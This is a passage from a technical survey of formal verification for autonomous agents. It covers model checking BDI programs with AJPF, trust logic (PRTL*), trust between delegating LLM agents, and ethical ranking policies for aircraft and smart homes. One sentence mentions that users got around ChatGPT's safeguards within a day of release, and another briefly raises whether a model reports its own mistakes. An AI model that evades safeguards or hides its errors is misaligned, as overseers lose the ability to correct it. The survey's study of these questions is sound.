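4. A decision-maker can do no better than choose well on the information it has. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a properly informed pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. For a program, engineers can check this.

They conclude that engineers should prove G Bel ¬*bad* instead of G ¬*bad*, and F Bel *good* instead of F *good*.

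Dennis and colleagues paraphrase G Bel ¬*bad* as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but strictly that phrase means G ¬Bel *bad*. The two formulas differ when the agent has no belief either way. They are equivalent if the language treats anything missing from the agent's list of beliefs as believed false, as Bordini and colleagues do. AJPF accepts only a simple fact after Bel, so engineers can use it to check G ¬Bel *bad* but not G Bel ¬*bad*.

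That formula is weak by itself, since an agent that ignores its sensors also satisfies it. More useful specifications connect beliefs to actions, as the rule about the corridor sign does. Fisher and colleagues also propose that an agent should never intend φ if it believes that achieving φ would eventually lead to something bad. AJPF's language cannot express this either, so engineers must name the dangerous choices one by one.

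The third premise depends on over-approximation, which means checking every run the real sensors could produce and some they could not. If none of these runs violates the specification, no real run does. The drawbacks are false alarms and a longer search. For example, when Dennis and colleagues checked a cruise-control agent, AJPF explored cases in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, although they point out that a faulty sensor could report this.

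In practice, a check can also cover too few runs. To keep the search manageable in their satellite study, Dennis and colleagues let perceptions change only when the agent acted, and supplied only some of the possible perceptions in each check. Their results therefore do not cover new perceptions that arrive while the agent is deliberating.

### When the beliefs are wrong

A misinformed agent can satisfy G ¬Bel *bad* while something bad happens. Dennis, Fisher and Webster describe an unmanned aircraft that takes evasive action whenever it believes a collision is possible, but whose radar detects only 90% of possible collisions. They exported the program's state graph from AJPF to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found a 90% chance that the aircraft would evade a possible collision. In a more elaborate model, where the aircraft also had to take off and follow navigation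 instructions, the chance fell to 30% because the aircraft sometimes landed or changed heading instead.

Fisher and colleagues accept that an agent's beliefs can be wrong, and call an agent "innocent" if it causes danger only because its beliefs were inaccurate. They separate whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs from whether those beliefs are accurate. This helps investigators find the cause of an accident, but people near the aircraft need both correct choices and accurate beliefs. Verifiers can therefore answer the objection by stating what they assume about the accuracy of the beliefs, so that other engineers can test or prove those assumptions separately.

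Dennis and colleagues do this for the robot that searches collapsed buildings. On a grid of nine squares, AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is in the same square as one.
- The robot believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there.
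- There is a human somewhere on the grid who does not move.

The robot will therefore really find the human. Suppose it never believed it saw anyone. The verified property implies that it would eventually believe it was in the human's square. The second assumption implies that it would actually be there, and the first that it would then believe it saw the human, which contradicts the supposition. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result for this grid. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the human could crawl into a square the robot has already searched.

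The same approach works for teams. Suppose a second robot lifts rubble, and write Bel₁ for the searcher's beliefs and Bel₂ for the lifter's. AJPF checks each robot alone, which gives the first two of these formulas, and the third is an assumption about the radio link:

- G(Bel₁ *found* → F Bel₁ *sent*)
- G(Bel₂ *received* → F Bel₂ *free*)
- G(Bel₁ *sent* → F Bel₂ *received*)

Chaining them gives G(Bel₁ *found* → F Bel₂ *free*), which means that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. The checker doesn't have to explore the combined states of both robots, which would multiply as the states of the two delivery robots did.

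### Satellites and cruise control

The satellite study used code that engineers had written without verification in mind. They had tested it in simulation and on hardware in a laboratory. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation and switch fuel lines if one of its thrusters breaks, and a leader agent assigns the positions. Dennis and colleagues ran these checks, among others, on a laptop:

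| Agent and conditions | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite; its plans succeed and no thruster breaks | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite; its plans succeed and only one thruster can break, always repairably | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite; planning succeeds and any of three thrusters can break | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
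| Leader; all four satellites respond | They have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader; all four satellites respond and are already in a square | They have formed a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The running time depends on both the number of states and how long AJPF takes to execute the Java code that produces each one. In the second row, Dennis and colleagues let only one thruster break because the automaton for all three was too large to build in a reasonable time.

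The checks revealed faults that testing had missed. In one case, a satellite had already abandoned its manoeuvre when it received a report that another thruster had broken. In another, the satellite received a report that a thruster it had repaired was broken again. The program had no suitable plan for these sequences, so the engineers added plans to handle them.

The cruise-control study combined AJPF with an existing proof about the physics of driving. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars avoid collisions if they accelerate freely only when a distance rule holds. The rule compares where the two cars would stop, allowing for the following car speeding up before its driver or controller reacts. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit, obeys the driver, and overtakes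 according to the UK Highway Code. AJPF verified G(*accelerate* → Bel *safe*), meaning that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is safe, and a similar formula for changing lanes. The agent's extra goals therefore never make it break the rule that the collision proof depends on, provided the car calculates *safe* correctly.

### Modelling the physics as well

KeYmaera belongs to an older approach based on hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes, such as "driving" and "braking", and in each mode differential equations describe how quantities like speed change. The system can stay in a mode only while that mode's condition holds, and rules set the starting values when it switches modes. A model checker calculates a region that contains all the values the quantities could reach in one mode, and uses it to find the possible starting values in the next.

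Verifying a hybrid automaton can establish facts about the world, such as that two cars never touch, which AJPF alone cannot. Dennis and colleagues list several reasons why this method is poorly suited to complicated decision-making. The region for each mode depends on the modes before it, so engineers usually have to analyse the whole system at once. Fully automatic checking works only for restricted classes of equations, and these require engineers to split a single logical decision into many small transitions. The automaton is also usually a model of the software rather than the software itself.

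Engineers who use hybrid automata often avoid these problems by leaving out the reasoning and letting the system make any possible decision. They may then get false alarms about choices that the real program would never make. AJPF instead checks the program's actual reasoning, but leaves out the physics and allows any possible input from the physical world. The two methods therefore complement each other in the cruise-control study.

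### Newer tools and current use

AJPF spends most of its time generating the state graph. Dennis, Fisher and Webster had it export the graph of a satellite leader to Spin, which then checked the formulas. For the simplest of six properties, this took 5 minutes 19 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 25 seconds for AJPF alone. For the most complex, AJPF alone ran out of memory while building the automaton, but the combined method finished in 9 minutes 13 seconds, and Spin used 22 seconds of that. An engineer checking many properties can generate the graph once and reuse it.

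Other researchers encode the rules of the BDI language itself, using tools such as the term-rewriting tool Maude and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. In *CAN-verify*, Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues translate programs in the CAN language into graphs, rewrite the graphs to generate every execution, and pass the result to PRISM. Gwendolen's interpreter always selects the first applicable plan, but the definitions of BDI languages usually allow any applicable plan, and this encoding can explore every choice. CAN-verify users can also write simple requirements in a fixed form of English.

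In one example, a drone analyses volcanic dust and takes photographs at the same time. The check showed that the mission sometimes fails because both tasks need the same memory and storage. It always succeeded when the drone did one task after the other. As is usual with such tools, larger problems take much longer to model. For a robot that patrols a building, the time to construct the model rose from seconds to hours as the number of floors increased to 20.

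The documented uses of AJPF are mostly research prototypes. Fisher and colleagues, for example, describe an agent for unmanned aircraft that AJPF checked against three of the UK's Rules of the Air, including the rule that an aircraft must not taxi without permission. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose using Gwendolen and AJPF for a rover that would inspect drums of nuclear waste, but they had not yet built the system.

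### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a much more ambitious version of formal verification, meant to cover powerful general-purpose AI as well. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

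They argue that testing cannot provide this kind of assurance. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Dennis and colleagues kept the physical world out of the model checker and added assumptions about it afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues need a world model from the start, because a rule such as "never cause a human to be harmed" concerns the effects of actions. They require the model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and to over-approximate where feasible. The guarantee can also use several world models, or a probability distribution over them, to allow for uncertainty about how the world works.

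Critics have concentrated on this component. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for building such a model. A commenter on his post replied that physicists do have a complete theory of the laws that govern everyday matter.

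The reply does not remove the difficulty, because nobody can calculate from particle physics whether a person will step in front of a robot. Over-approximation helps, because a model that allows for every possible step does not need to predict which one the person will take. But if the model allows people to appear anywhere at any moment, nobody can prove a moving robot safe in it. Someone has to decide which possibilities to exclude, using evidence from outside the proof.

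The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as its first director. His successor, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had progressed faster than expected, so by May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general tools for modelling and proof. The programme originally also aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its safety. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

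ARIA also cancelled a planned round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, and made cybersecurity the main focus. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of real software and hardware. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The critics' objection is weaker for software, because the code and the definition of its programming language already supply much of the world model.

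## Trust between agents as a measurable property

The proof about the two rescue robots worked because engineers could check both programs. Often an agent must work with a person, or with a machine whose program it cannot inspect, and can only estimate what its partner will do. Cognitive trust is one agent's subjective judgement that another is able and willing to do a given task. If that judgement is a number calculated from the agent's beliefs, engineers can put it in a specification. For example, they could require a self-driving car to hand over control only if it trusts the driver, with probability at least 0.95, to take the wheel.

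### Credentials, experience and judgement

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) distinguishes cognitive trust from trust based on credentials and trust based on experience. Suppose the delivery robot comes to a locked door. An electronic lock that opens for any robot with a valid key relies on credentials, without predicting what the robot will do inside. If a guard has opened the door on 45 of the robot's 50 visits, the robot can use that experience to give him a score of 0.9, much as online marketplaces rate sellers. Cognitive trust depends on the robot's beliefs about whether the guard has the right key and is willing to leave his desk. A robot that learns he has lost his key can lower its cognitive trust at once, while the score would fall only after he had failed to open the door.

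Trust also differs from reliance, which is an action, and from trustworthiness, which is a fact about the partner. A robot that expects the guard to open the door trusts him, even if it then takes another route, and a robot with no other route may rely on a guard it doubts. A guard who opens the door for every robot is trustworthy, even if a new robot expects him to refuse.

### What a trusting agent believes

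The logic of Huang and colleagues builds on a theory by two cognitive scientists, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. They hold that an agent trusts another only in relation to something it wants, and they list seven main beliefs that make up trust. Huang and colleagues formalise three of them:

- Competence: the partner is able to do the task.
- Disposition: the partner will actually do it, which for a partner with a mind of its own means that it is willing.
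- Dependence: the agent needs the partner (strong dependence), or is at least better off relying on it (weak dependence).

An agent's degree of trust in a partner can be calculated by multiplying its certainty that the partner has the opportunity, the ability and the will to do the task. Suppose a robot is certain that a guard has the opportunity, 50% sure that he has the key he needs, and 90% sure that he is willing. Its trust in him is 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Its trust in a second guard is also 0.45 if it is certain that he has the opportunity, 90% sure that he has the key, and 50% sure that he is willing.

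The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to the concepts of risk and probability. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that this would follow if trust were only a subjective probability. But the single figure of 0.45 does not show that one guard needs a key and the other needs a reason to help. They add that people may rely on one partner and not another even when the overall probability is the same.

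The multiplication assumes that the factors are independent, which is doubtful. A guard who suspects he has the wrong key is less likely to get up and try it. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves list the partner's self-confidence among the things a trusting agent should believe in.

Earlier logicians formalised the theory without numbers. *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation* defines trust in terms of a goal, capability, power and willingness. In a logic of this kind, agent i trusts agent j to do α in order to achieve φ if i has the goal φ and believes that j can do α, that doing α would achieve φ, and that j intends to do α. The paper avoids numbers on the grounds that they lose important properties of trust. However, such a definition gives only a yes or no, so it cannot express a requirement such as "at least 0.95". Huang and colleagues use numbers but keep competence and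 disposition separate.

### Building the logic

Their running example is an investment game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40 and then either shares the 40 equally or keeps it all. The entries below give Alice's money first:

| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| Alice withholds | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

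If Bob cares only about money, he will keep the 40 dollars, so Alice should withhold hers. Experiments with people have not confirmed this prediction. Bob may also value Alice's trust. If gaining it is worth 5 dollars to him and losing it costs him 20, then sharing is worth 25 dollars to him and keeping the money is worth only 20. Probabilistic rational temporal logic (PRTL*), which Huang and colleagues build in five stages, represents such motives explicitly.

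A **stochastic game** has a finite set of states. In each state, every agent chooses an action, and a function T gives the probability T(s, a)(s′) that the combined action a leads from state s to state s′. Agents can take turns, as Alice and Bob do, if the waiting agent chooses to do nothing.

The logic PCTL* adds an operator P to the temporal operators of LTL. P≥q(ψ) holds if ψ has probability at least q whatever strategies the agents follow, and P≤q(ψ) holds if ψ has probability at most q whatever strategies they follow. If Alice's two strategies are to invest with probability 0.3 and to invest with probability 0.9, then P≤0.9(X *invest*) is true at the start of the game.

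Each agent has a set of goals and one intention, which determines how it acts. Alice invests with probability 0.9 if she is active and 0.3 if she is passive. Bob is either an investor, who wants long-term profit, or an opportunist. An investor intends to share if his belief that Alice is active is above 0.7, and an opportunist always intends to keep the money. The players see each other's actions but not each other's goals or intentions. The model separates an agent's *legal* intentions, which it could adopt, from its *possible* intentions, which it might really adopt given its goals and what has happened. For example, sharing is one of an opportunist's legal intentions but not one of his possible intentions.

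A preference function gives the probabilities that one agent assigns in advance to another's goals and intentions. Despite its name, it does not describe what the first agent wants. For example, Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. She also thinks an investor would share with probability 3/4 and an opportunist never would. Bob assigns probability 2/3 to Alice being active.

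These probabilities turn belief into ordinary conditional probability. If h is one possible history of the game, including the hidden goals, then agent A's belief in h is

be(A, h) = Pr(A, h) ÷ (the sum of Pr(A, h′) over every history h′ that looks the same to A),

where Pr(A, h) is the probability of h according to A's preference functions. When Alice invests, Bob compares two histories. In one she is active and invests, with probability 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, and in the other she is passive and invests, with probability 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1. His belief that she is active therefore rises from 2/3 to 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 6/7, or about 0.86. This takes it past 0.7, so an investor decides to share because Alice has invested. Castelfranchi and Falcone likewise point out that being trusted can give someone a reason to deserve it.

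**Belief and trust.** Provided each agent's goals and intention fix its behaviour, the new operators have these definitions:

- Bel≥q(A, ψ) holds if Σ be(A, h) × Pr(ψ after h) ≥ q.
- CT≥q(A, B, ψ) holds if Σ be(A, h) × max Pr(ψ after h, if B adopts x) ≥ q, where x ranges over B's legal intentions.
- DT≥q(A, B, ψ) holds if Σ be(A, h) × min Pr(ψ after h, if B adopts x) ≥ q, where x ranges over B's possible intentions.

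Each sum covers all the histories that A cannot tell apart. Belief is the average probability of ψ over those histories, weighted by how likely A thinks each one is. Competence trust (CT) is the same average, assuming B adopts the most helpful intention open to it. Disposition trust (DT) is the average assuming B adopts the least helpful intention it might really adopt.

Operators can also be nested. For example, Bel≥0.7(Bob, DT≥0.5(Alice, Bob, F *share*)) means that Bob believes, with probability at least 0.7, that Alice's trust in his willingness to share is at least 0.5. Huang and colleagues also define dependence. Alice strongly depends on Bob for ψ if she believes that his choice of intention decides whether ψ reaches the required probability.

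### How far Alice should trust Bob

Once Alice has invested, she wants to know whether Bob will share.

| | If Bob is an investor (belief 1/2) | If Bob is an opportunist (belief 1/2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Belief that he will share | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

Alice is certain that Bob is able to share but has only 50% trust in his willingness. Her belief that he will share is even lower, because she thinks an investor shares three times in four, when Bob's actual rule makes an investor share every time.

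Disposition trust therefore uses information about Bob's rule that Alice does not have. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using Alice's own preference function may be more realistic, and this would reduce her disposition trust to 3/8. The definition also takes the minimum over possible intentions, so if an investor had even a 1% chance of deciding to keep the money, Alice's disposition trust would drop from 1/2 to 0. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give agents few possible intentions at a time.

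The payoffs determine when Alice should invest, although Huang and colleagues do not calculate this. If she assigns probability p to sharing, investing brings her 20p dollars on average, while withholding brings her a certain 10 dollars, so investing has the higher expected payoff only if p is above 1/2. At her actual belief of 3/8, she would expect 7.50 dollars from investing and should withhold, unless she values something besides the money.

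We can extend the example to a second round with the same stakes and Bob's goals unchanged. Alice estimates a 3/8 chance that Bob is an investor who shares, a 1/8 chance that he is an investor who keeps the money, and a 1/2 chance that he is an opportunist who keeps it. If he shared in the first round, he must be an investor. If he kept the money, the chance that he is an investor is 1/8 ÷ (1/8 + 1/2) = 1/5.

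| What Alice has seen | Disposition trust | Belief that he will share | Average return if she invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 3/8 | $7.50 |
| Bob shared | 1 | 3/4 | $15 |
| Bob kept the money | 1/5 | 3/20 | $3 |

A single observation is enough to make investing worthwhile. But Alice only sees what Bob does if she invests, so if she withholds because of her initial belief, she never learns whether that belief was wrong.

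### Over-trust and calibration

Trust is calibrated if it matches the partner's trustworthiness. About 60% of the partners to whom Alice gives a 60% chance of sharing should share, so no single game can show whether she is calibrated. Over-trust in a machine can be deadly. Huang and colleagues attribute a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 to a driver who relied too much on the car's autopilot.

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish two errors that look like over-trust. Suppose Alice can keep 10 dollars or invest them with Bob, in which case she gets 20 dollars if he shares and nothing if he doesn't. She may think Bob has a 60% chance of sharing when the true figure is 20%, so she invests expecting 12 dollars and gets 4 on average. Or she may correctly judge the chance to be 40% and invest anyway, accepting an average of 8 dollars instead of a certain 10. Better information would correct the first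 error but not the second, which comes from her attitude to risk. They also describe an agent that is too cautious because it keeps paying for more evidence when it already has enough to delegate.

An agent that trusts a partner too much supervises it too loosely and gives it open-ended tasks that it cannot handle. An agent that trusts too little passes over good partners, wastes time on checks, and gives instructions so detailed that the partner cannot use its own knowledge.

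### What an algorithm can check

Huang and colleagues proved that model checking PRTL* is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every game and formula. The problem is difficult because beliefs depend on the whole history. Even a game with a few states can generate infinitely many different probabilities as observations accumulate, so a checker cannot list them all the way it lists states.

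The proof uses probabilistic automata, which read a string of symbols and move between states at random. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some string makes it accept with at least a given probability. Huang and colleagues translate any such automaton into a game and a formula about one agent's beliefs. Checking the formula would answer the question about the automaton, so no algorithm can check every such formula. Working out agents' intentions from rules such as Bob's 0.7 threshold is undecidable for the same reason.

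Three restricted versions of the logic are decidable:

| Version | What it can check | Main restrictions | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Beliefs and trust over a fixed number of steps, including rules like Bob's | No U, F or G; limited nesting | At most exponential time |
| PRTL₁* | Long-run behaviour, using U, F and G | One agent's beliefs and trust; no nesting; no rules like Bob's | Polynomial memory, but possibly exponential time |
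| PQRTL₁* | Whether an agent eventually becomes certain of a lasting fact, or fully trusts another about it | Formulas of one fixed form | Polynomial time |

PRTL₁* also requires that the truth of a trust formula depend only on which situations the agent considers possible, not on their exact probabilities. This excludes a repeated game in which Bob's belief that Alice is active gradually rises past 0.7 while he still thinks she might be passive. Huang and colleagues considered BPRTL* the most practical of the three and planned to build a model checker for it.

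### Measuring people's expectations

Every result depends on the preference functions, which are hard to measure in people. If Alice thought at the start that Bob had a 3/4 chance of being an investor, she would put the probability of sharing at 9/16 and invest. Huang and colleagues suggest equal probabilities when an agent knows nothing, but the result then depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. Adding a second kind of opportunist to the model would lower Bob's chance of being an investor from 1/2 to 1/3. Asking people directly may not help much. *Trust Versus Rationality* argues that people in trust games are guided more by morality and social obligation than by gain and loss, and may not know what leads them to trust.

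Researchers have therefore fitted models of trust to people's behaviour. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) treats trust as a hidden quantity that changes as a robot succeeds or fails at clearing objects from a table. It uses data from online participants to estimate how trust changes and how that trust affects a person's decision to step in. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) combines a similar model with temporal logic and measures trust with a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7. A score of 5 is not a probability, so an engineer could not use it directly in a PRTL* formula.

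People's initial trust and their reactions to a robot's performance also vary in these experiments. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a model fitted to 16 people gave a 0.94 probability that a participant began with low trust. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the robot had failed repeatedly in the practice trials. If so, the figure does not measure people's trust before they meet a robot. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted models to individuals in a study of 51 people supervising a robot. It classed the response of trust to the robot's performance as ambivalent for 59.2% of them, pessimistic for 32.6% and optimistic for 8.2%, so a single model of the average person would misdescribe many of them.

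None of these models separates competence from disposition, so they do not test the distinction at the centre of PRTL*. The Oxford thesis *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming* comes closer, with software that represents agents' beliefs, goals and emotions and learns their characteristics from data. When people played the trust game against a bot, the software predicted their behaviour as well as the best existing methods, and sometimes better. This supports modelling trust through beliefs and goals, but the software does not prove formulas about behaviour.

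### Delegation between language-model agents

LLM agents increasingly delegate work to each other, and recent designs mainly use credentials and experience to decide how much one agent should trust another. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) bases trust on identity, software attestation, provenance, policy, history, behaviour and context, and records what each delegation permits. For example, a planning agent lets a summarising agent read a case and write a summary until a set time, but not change the case or use the external network. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes signed credentials that record an agent's reputation for particular kinds of work, and would give more authority to agents that have earned more trust. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) notes that more trust between agents improves task success but also increases exposure to misuse, so it links trust to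 permissions that the system can withdraw.

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish levels of delegation, from merely relying on another agent to agreeing with that agent that it will do the task. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws on this distinction to propose a formal mandate that states a delegation's purpose, scope and duration, and whether the agent may pass the task on.

Disposition trust is harder to apply to these agents because a language model has no list of intentions to look up. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) instead define trust by behaviour, as a shortcut in which an agent stops checking what its partner does. By this definition, a planning agent that checks one summary in ten trusts the summarising agent more than one that checks every summary. Checks are easy to count, but the count does not show whether the planner doubts its partner's competence or willingness.

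*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures something closer to a preference function. It estimates how much a language model tends to repay trust in a version of the trust game, by building a chain of responses that converges on the model's prior expectations. An agent in Alice's position could use this estimate as its starting belief about a partner that runs on the same model. However, a tendency to share money in a game may be a poor predictor of whether the model will finish a coding task or report its own mistakes.

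## Ethical principles as rankings and tests of action

Formulas about belief, intention and trust describe how an agent decides and what others can expect of it. An ethical specification has to cover what the agent ought to do, including when every option is bad. For example, the rule "never cause harm" does not determine what an aircraft should do when it is running out of fuel and has nowhere safe to land.

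### Duties that follow a broken duty

Deontic logic is the logic of duties. Its basic operator is O, where O p means that p is obligatory. An outcome is forbidden if its absence is obligatory (O ¬p), and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O ¬p). In the standard version, O p is true if p holds in every ideal world (a possible world in which all duties are met), and there must be at least one such world.

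This works well until somebody breaks a rule. Suppose the delivery robot has three instructions about the closed corridor, and has just driven into it:

- It must not enter: O ¬*enter*.
- If it stays out, it must not sound its alarm: O(¬*enter* → ¬*alarm*).
- If it does enter, it must sound its alarm to warn the builders: *enter* → O *alarm*.

In every ideal world the robot stays out and keeps quiet, so the first two formulas imply O ¬*alarm*. But the robot has entered, so the third implies O *alarm*. No ideal world can satisfy both, so three sensible instructions become contradictory in this logic. Writing the third as O(*enter* → *alarm*) removes the contradiction but makes the instruction empty, because the robot never enters in an ideal world and O(*enter* → ¬*alarm*) is therefore also true. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, and logicians call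 the third instruction a contrary-to-duty obligation.

A common fix is to rank all possible worlds from better to worse. The conditional duty O(*alarm* | *enter*) is then true if the alarm sounds in the best of the worlds where the robot has entered. The robot's duty therefore depends on comparing imperfect options.

### Ranking principles

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) give a BDI agent a ranking of this kind, which they call an ethical policy. Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definition in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. An ethical principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause ¬φ or allow it to happen. An ethical policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ orders them by how unethical it is to violate each one. The order must be total, so the agent can compare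 any two principles, though it may rank violations of both as equally serious.

The earlier paper *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, contrasts ethical policies with contrary-to-duty obligations. The robot's duty to sound the alarm applies only once it has entered the corridor, whereas every principle in an ethical policy always applies.

The paper's agent controls an unmanned aircraft. It normally follows plans that engineers have already verified against the Rules of the Air. If none of them applies, or the one it has tried isn't working, it asks a separate planner for new plans. The planner labels each plan with the principles it might violate, and the agent compares the plans in this way:

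1. The plan whose worst violation is less serious is more ethical.
2. If their worst violations are equally serious, the plan with fewer violations at that rank is more ethical.
3. If the numbers are also equal, the agent repeats the comparison at the next rank down. Plans that match at every rank are equally ethical.

Some earlier designs could only forbid actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes one such design, Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which blocks any lethal action that violates a prohibition. Unlike a weapon, which can hold its fire, an aircraft in trouble has to act, so the ranking lets it violate a principle when it has no better choice.

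### The emergency landing

Dennis and Fisher give the example of an aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks four principles, from most to least serious to violate: "do not harm people", "do not harm animals", "do not damage self" and "do not damage property". The earlier paper describes a similar landing without the empty field and uses a more detailed list of principles, in which higher numbers mark more serious violations.

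| Option | Violations under the four-principle policy | Violations in the earlier, more detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | Not available |
| Empty public road | Property | Infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with power lines | Property | Infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |

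Under the four-principle policy, the aircraft should choose the empty field if it can and the field with people only as a last resort. The road and the power lines rank equally because each violates only the property principle. The more detailed list ranks the road higher because landing among the power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground.

Dennis and Fisher used AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, to try every combination of available landing sites. They confirmed that the aircraft takes a worse option only when every better one is unavailable. For example, it lands on the road only if the agent does not believe there is an empty field, which can be written as G(*land_on_road* → ¬Bel *empty_field*).

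In the earlier paper, Dennis and colleagues also checked a scenario in which an aircraft meets an intruder head-on. The rules require the aircraft to turn right, but the intruder keeps approaching. The planner then offers a left turn, a return to base or an emergency landing, and any of these may fail. The checker explored 54 states and took less than half a minute per formula. It verified that if the chosen plan violates a principle, every untried alternative violates one at least as serious.

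That formula is slightly weaker than "the agent always chooses the most ethical plan". In the landing example, an aircraft that chose the power lines over the road would also satisfy it, because both plans violate the infrastructure principle at rank 4. According to the paper, similar formulas can close this gap. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) lists a more thorough check, which replaces the named plans with anonymous ones and tries every combination of violations.

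None of these checks can show whether the policy itself is right, so a mistake in it could easily go unnoticed. In another example from the earlier paper, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks a collision with the manned aircraft as the worst outcome and damage to the unmanned aircraft as the least serious, and it reports that the agent turns left. The program printed beside it lists the four ranks in reverse. This is probably a misprint, but under the paper's own comparison rule, an agent with that list would continue towards the manned aircraft. It would also pass the check, because it would be choosing the least unethical plan according to its policy.

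The guarantee also depends on the planner's labels, since the 2016 paper guarantees only the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". The policy does not account for how likely or severe a violation is, so a plan with a tiny risk of bruising someone ranks below one that is certain to destroy a power station. GenEth, another system in Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey, can make finer trade-offs. It scores options on features such as privacy and safety, and learns from ethicists' judgements how large a loss on one feature outweighs a given loss on another.

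### The doctrine of double effect

A different approach is to test whether each action is permissible, as the doctrine of double effect does. The doctrine has its roots in Catholic theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it sometimes permits causing a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even though causing the same harm as a means to that result would be wrong. For example, the doctrine may allow someone to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, because the five would be saved even if nobody were on the other track. It does not allow pushing a person in front of the trolley to stop it.

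Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, built a software library that applies this doctrine and other ethical principles to a causal model. Juno, a later version of the system, runs inside the same framework as AJPF. In Dennis and Fisher's account, the model for double effect contains:

- the **actions** the agent can take, **background facts** about the situation, and possible **consequences**;
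- a **mechanism** for each consequence, which is a formula for when it happens;
- a **utility** for each action, fact and consequence, which is a number for how good or bad it is;
- a list of the consequences that each action is **intended** to have.

One thing causes another in the model if both are true and the second would be false without the first. To test this, the software sets the first to false, ignores its mechanism, and recalculates everything that depends on it. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

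1. The action itself does not have negative utility.
2. None of its intended consequences has negative utility.
3. At least one of its intended consequences has positive utility.
4. No consequence with negative utility causes one with positive utility.
5. The utilities of all the consequences that happen add up to more than zero.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher applied these conditions to a smart home that controls the lights and can tell the occupants to evacuate. There is a fire at night. The main mechanisms are:

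- *lights_on* := *turn_lights_on*
- *can_see* := *lights_on* ∨ *daylight*
- *leave* := *evacuate* ∧ *can_see*
- *safe* := *leave* ∨ ¬*danger*

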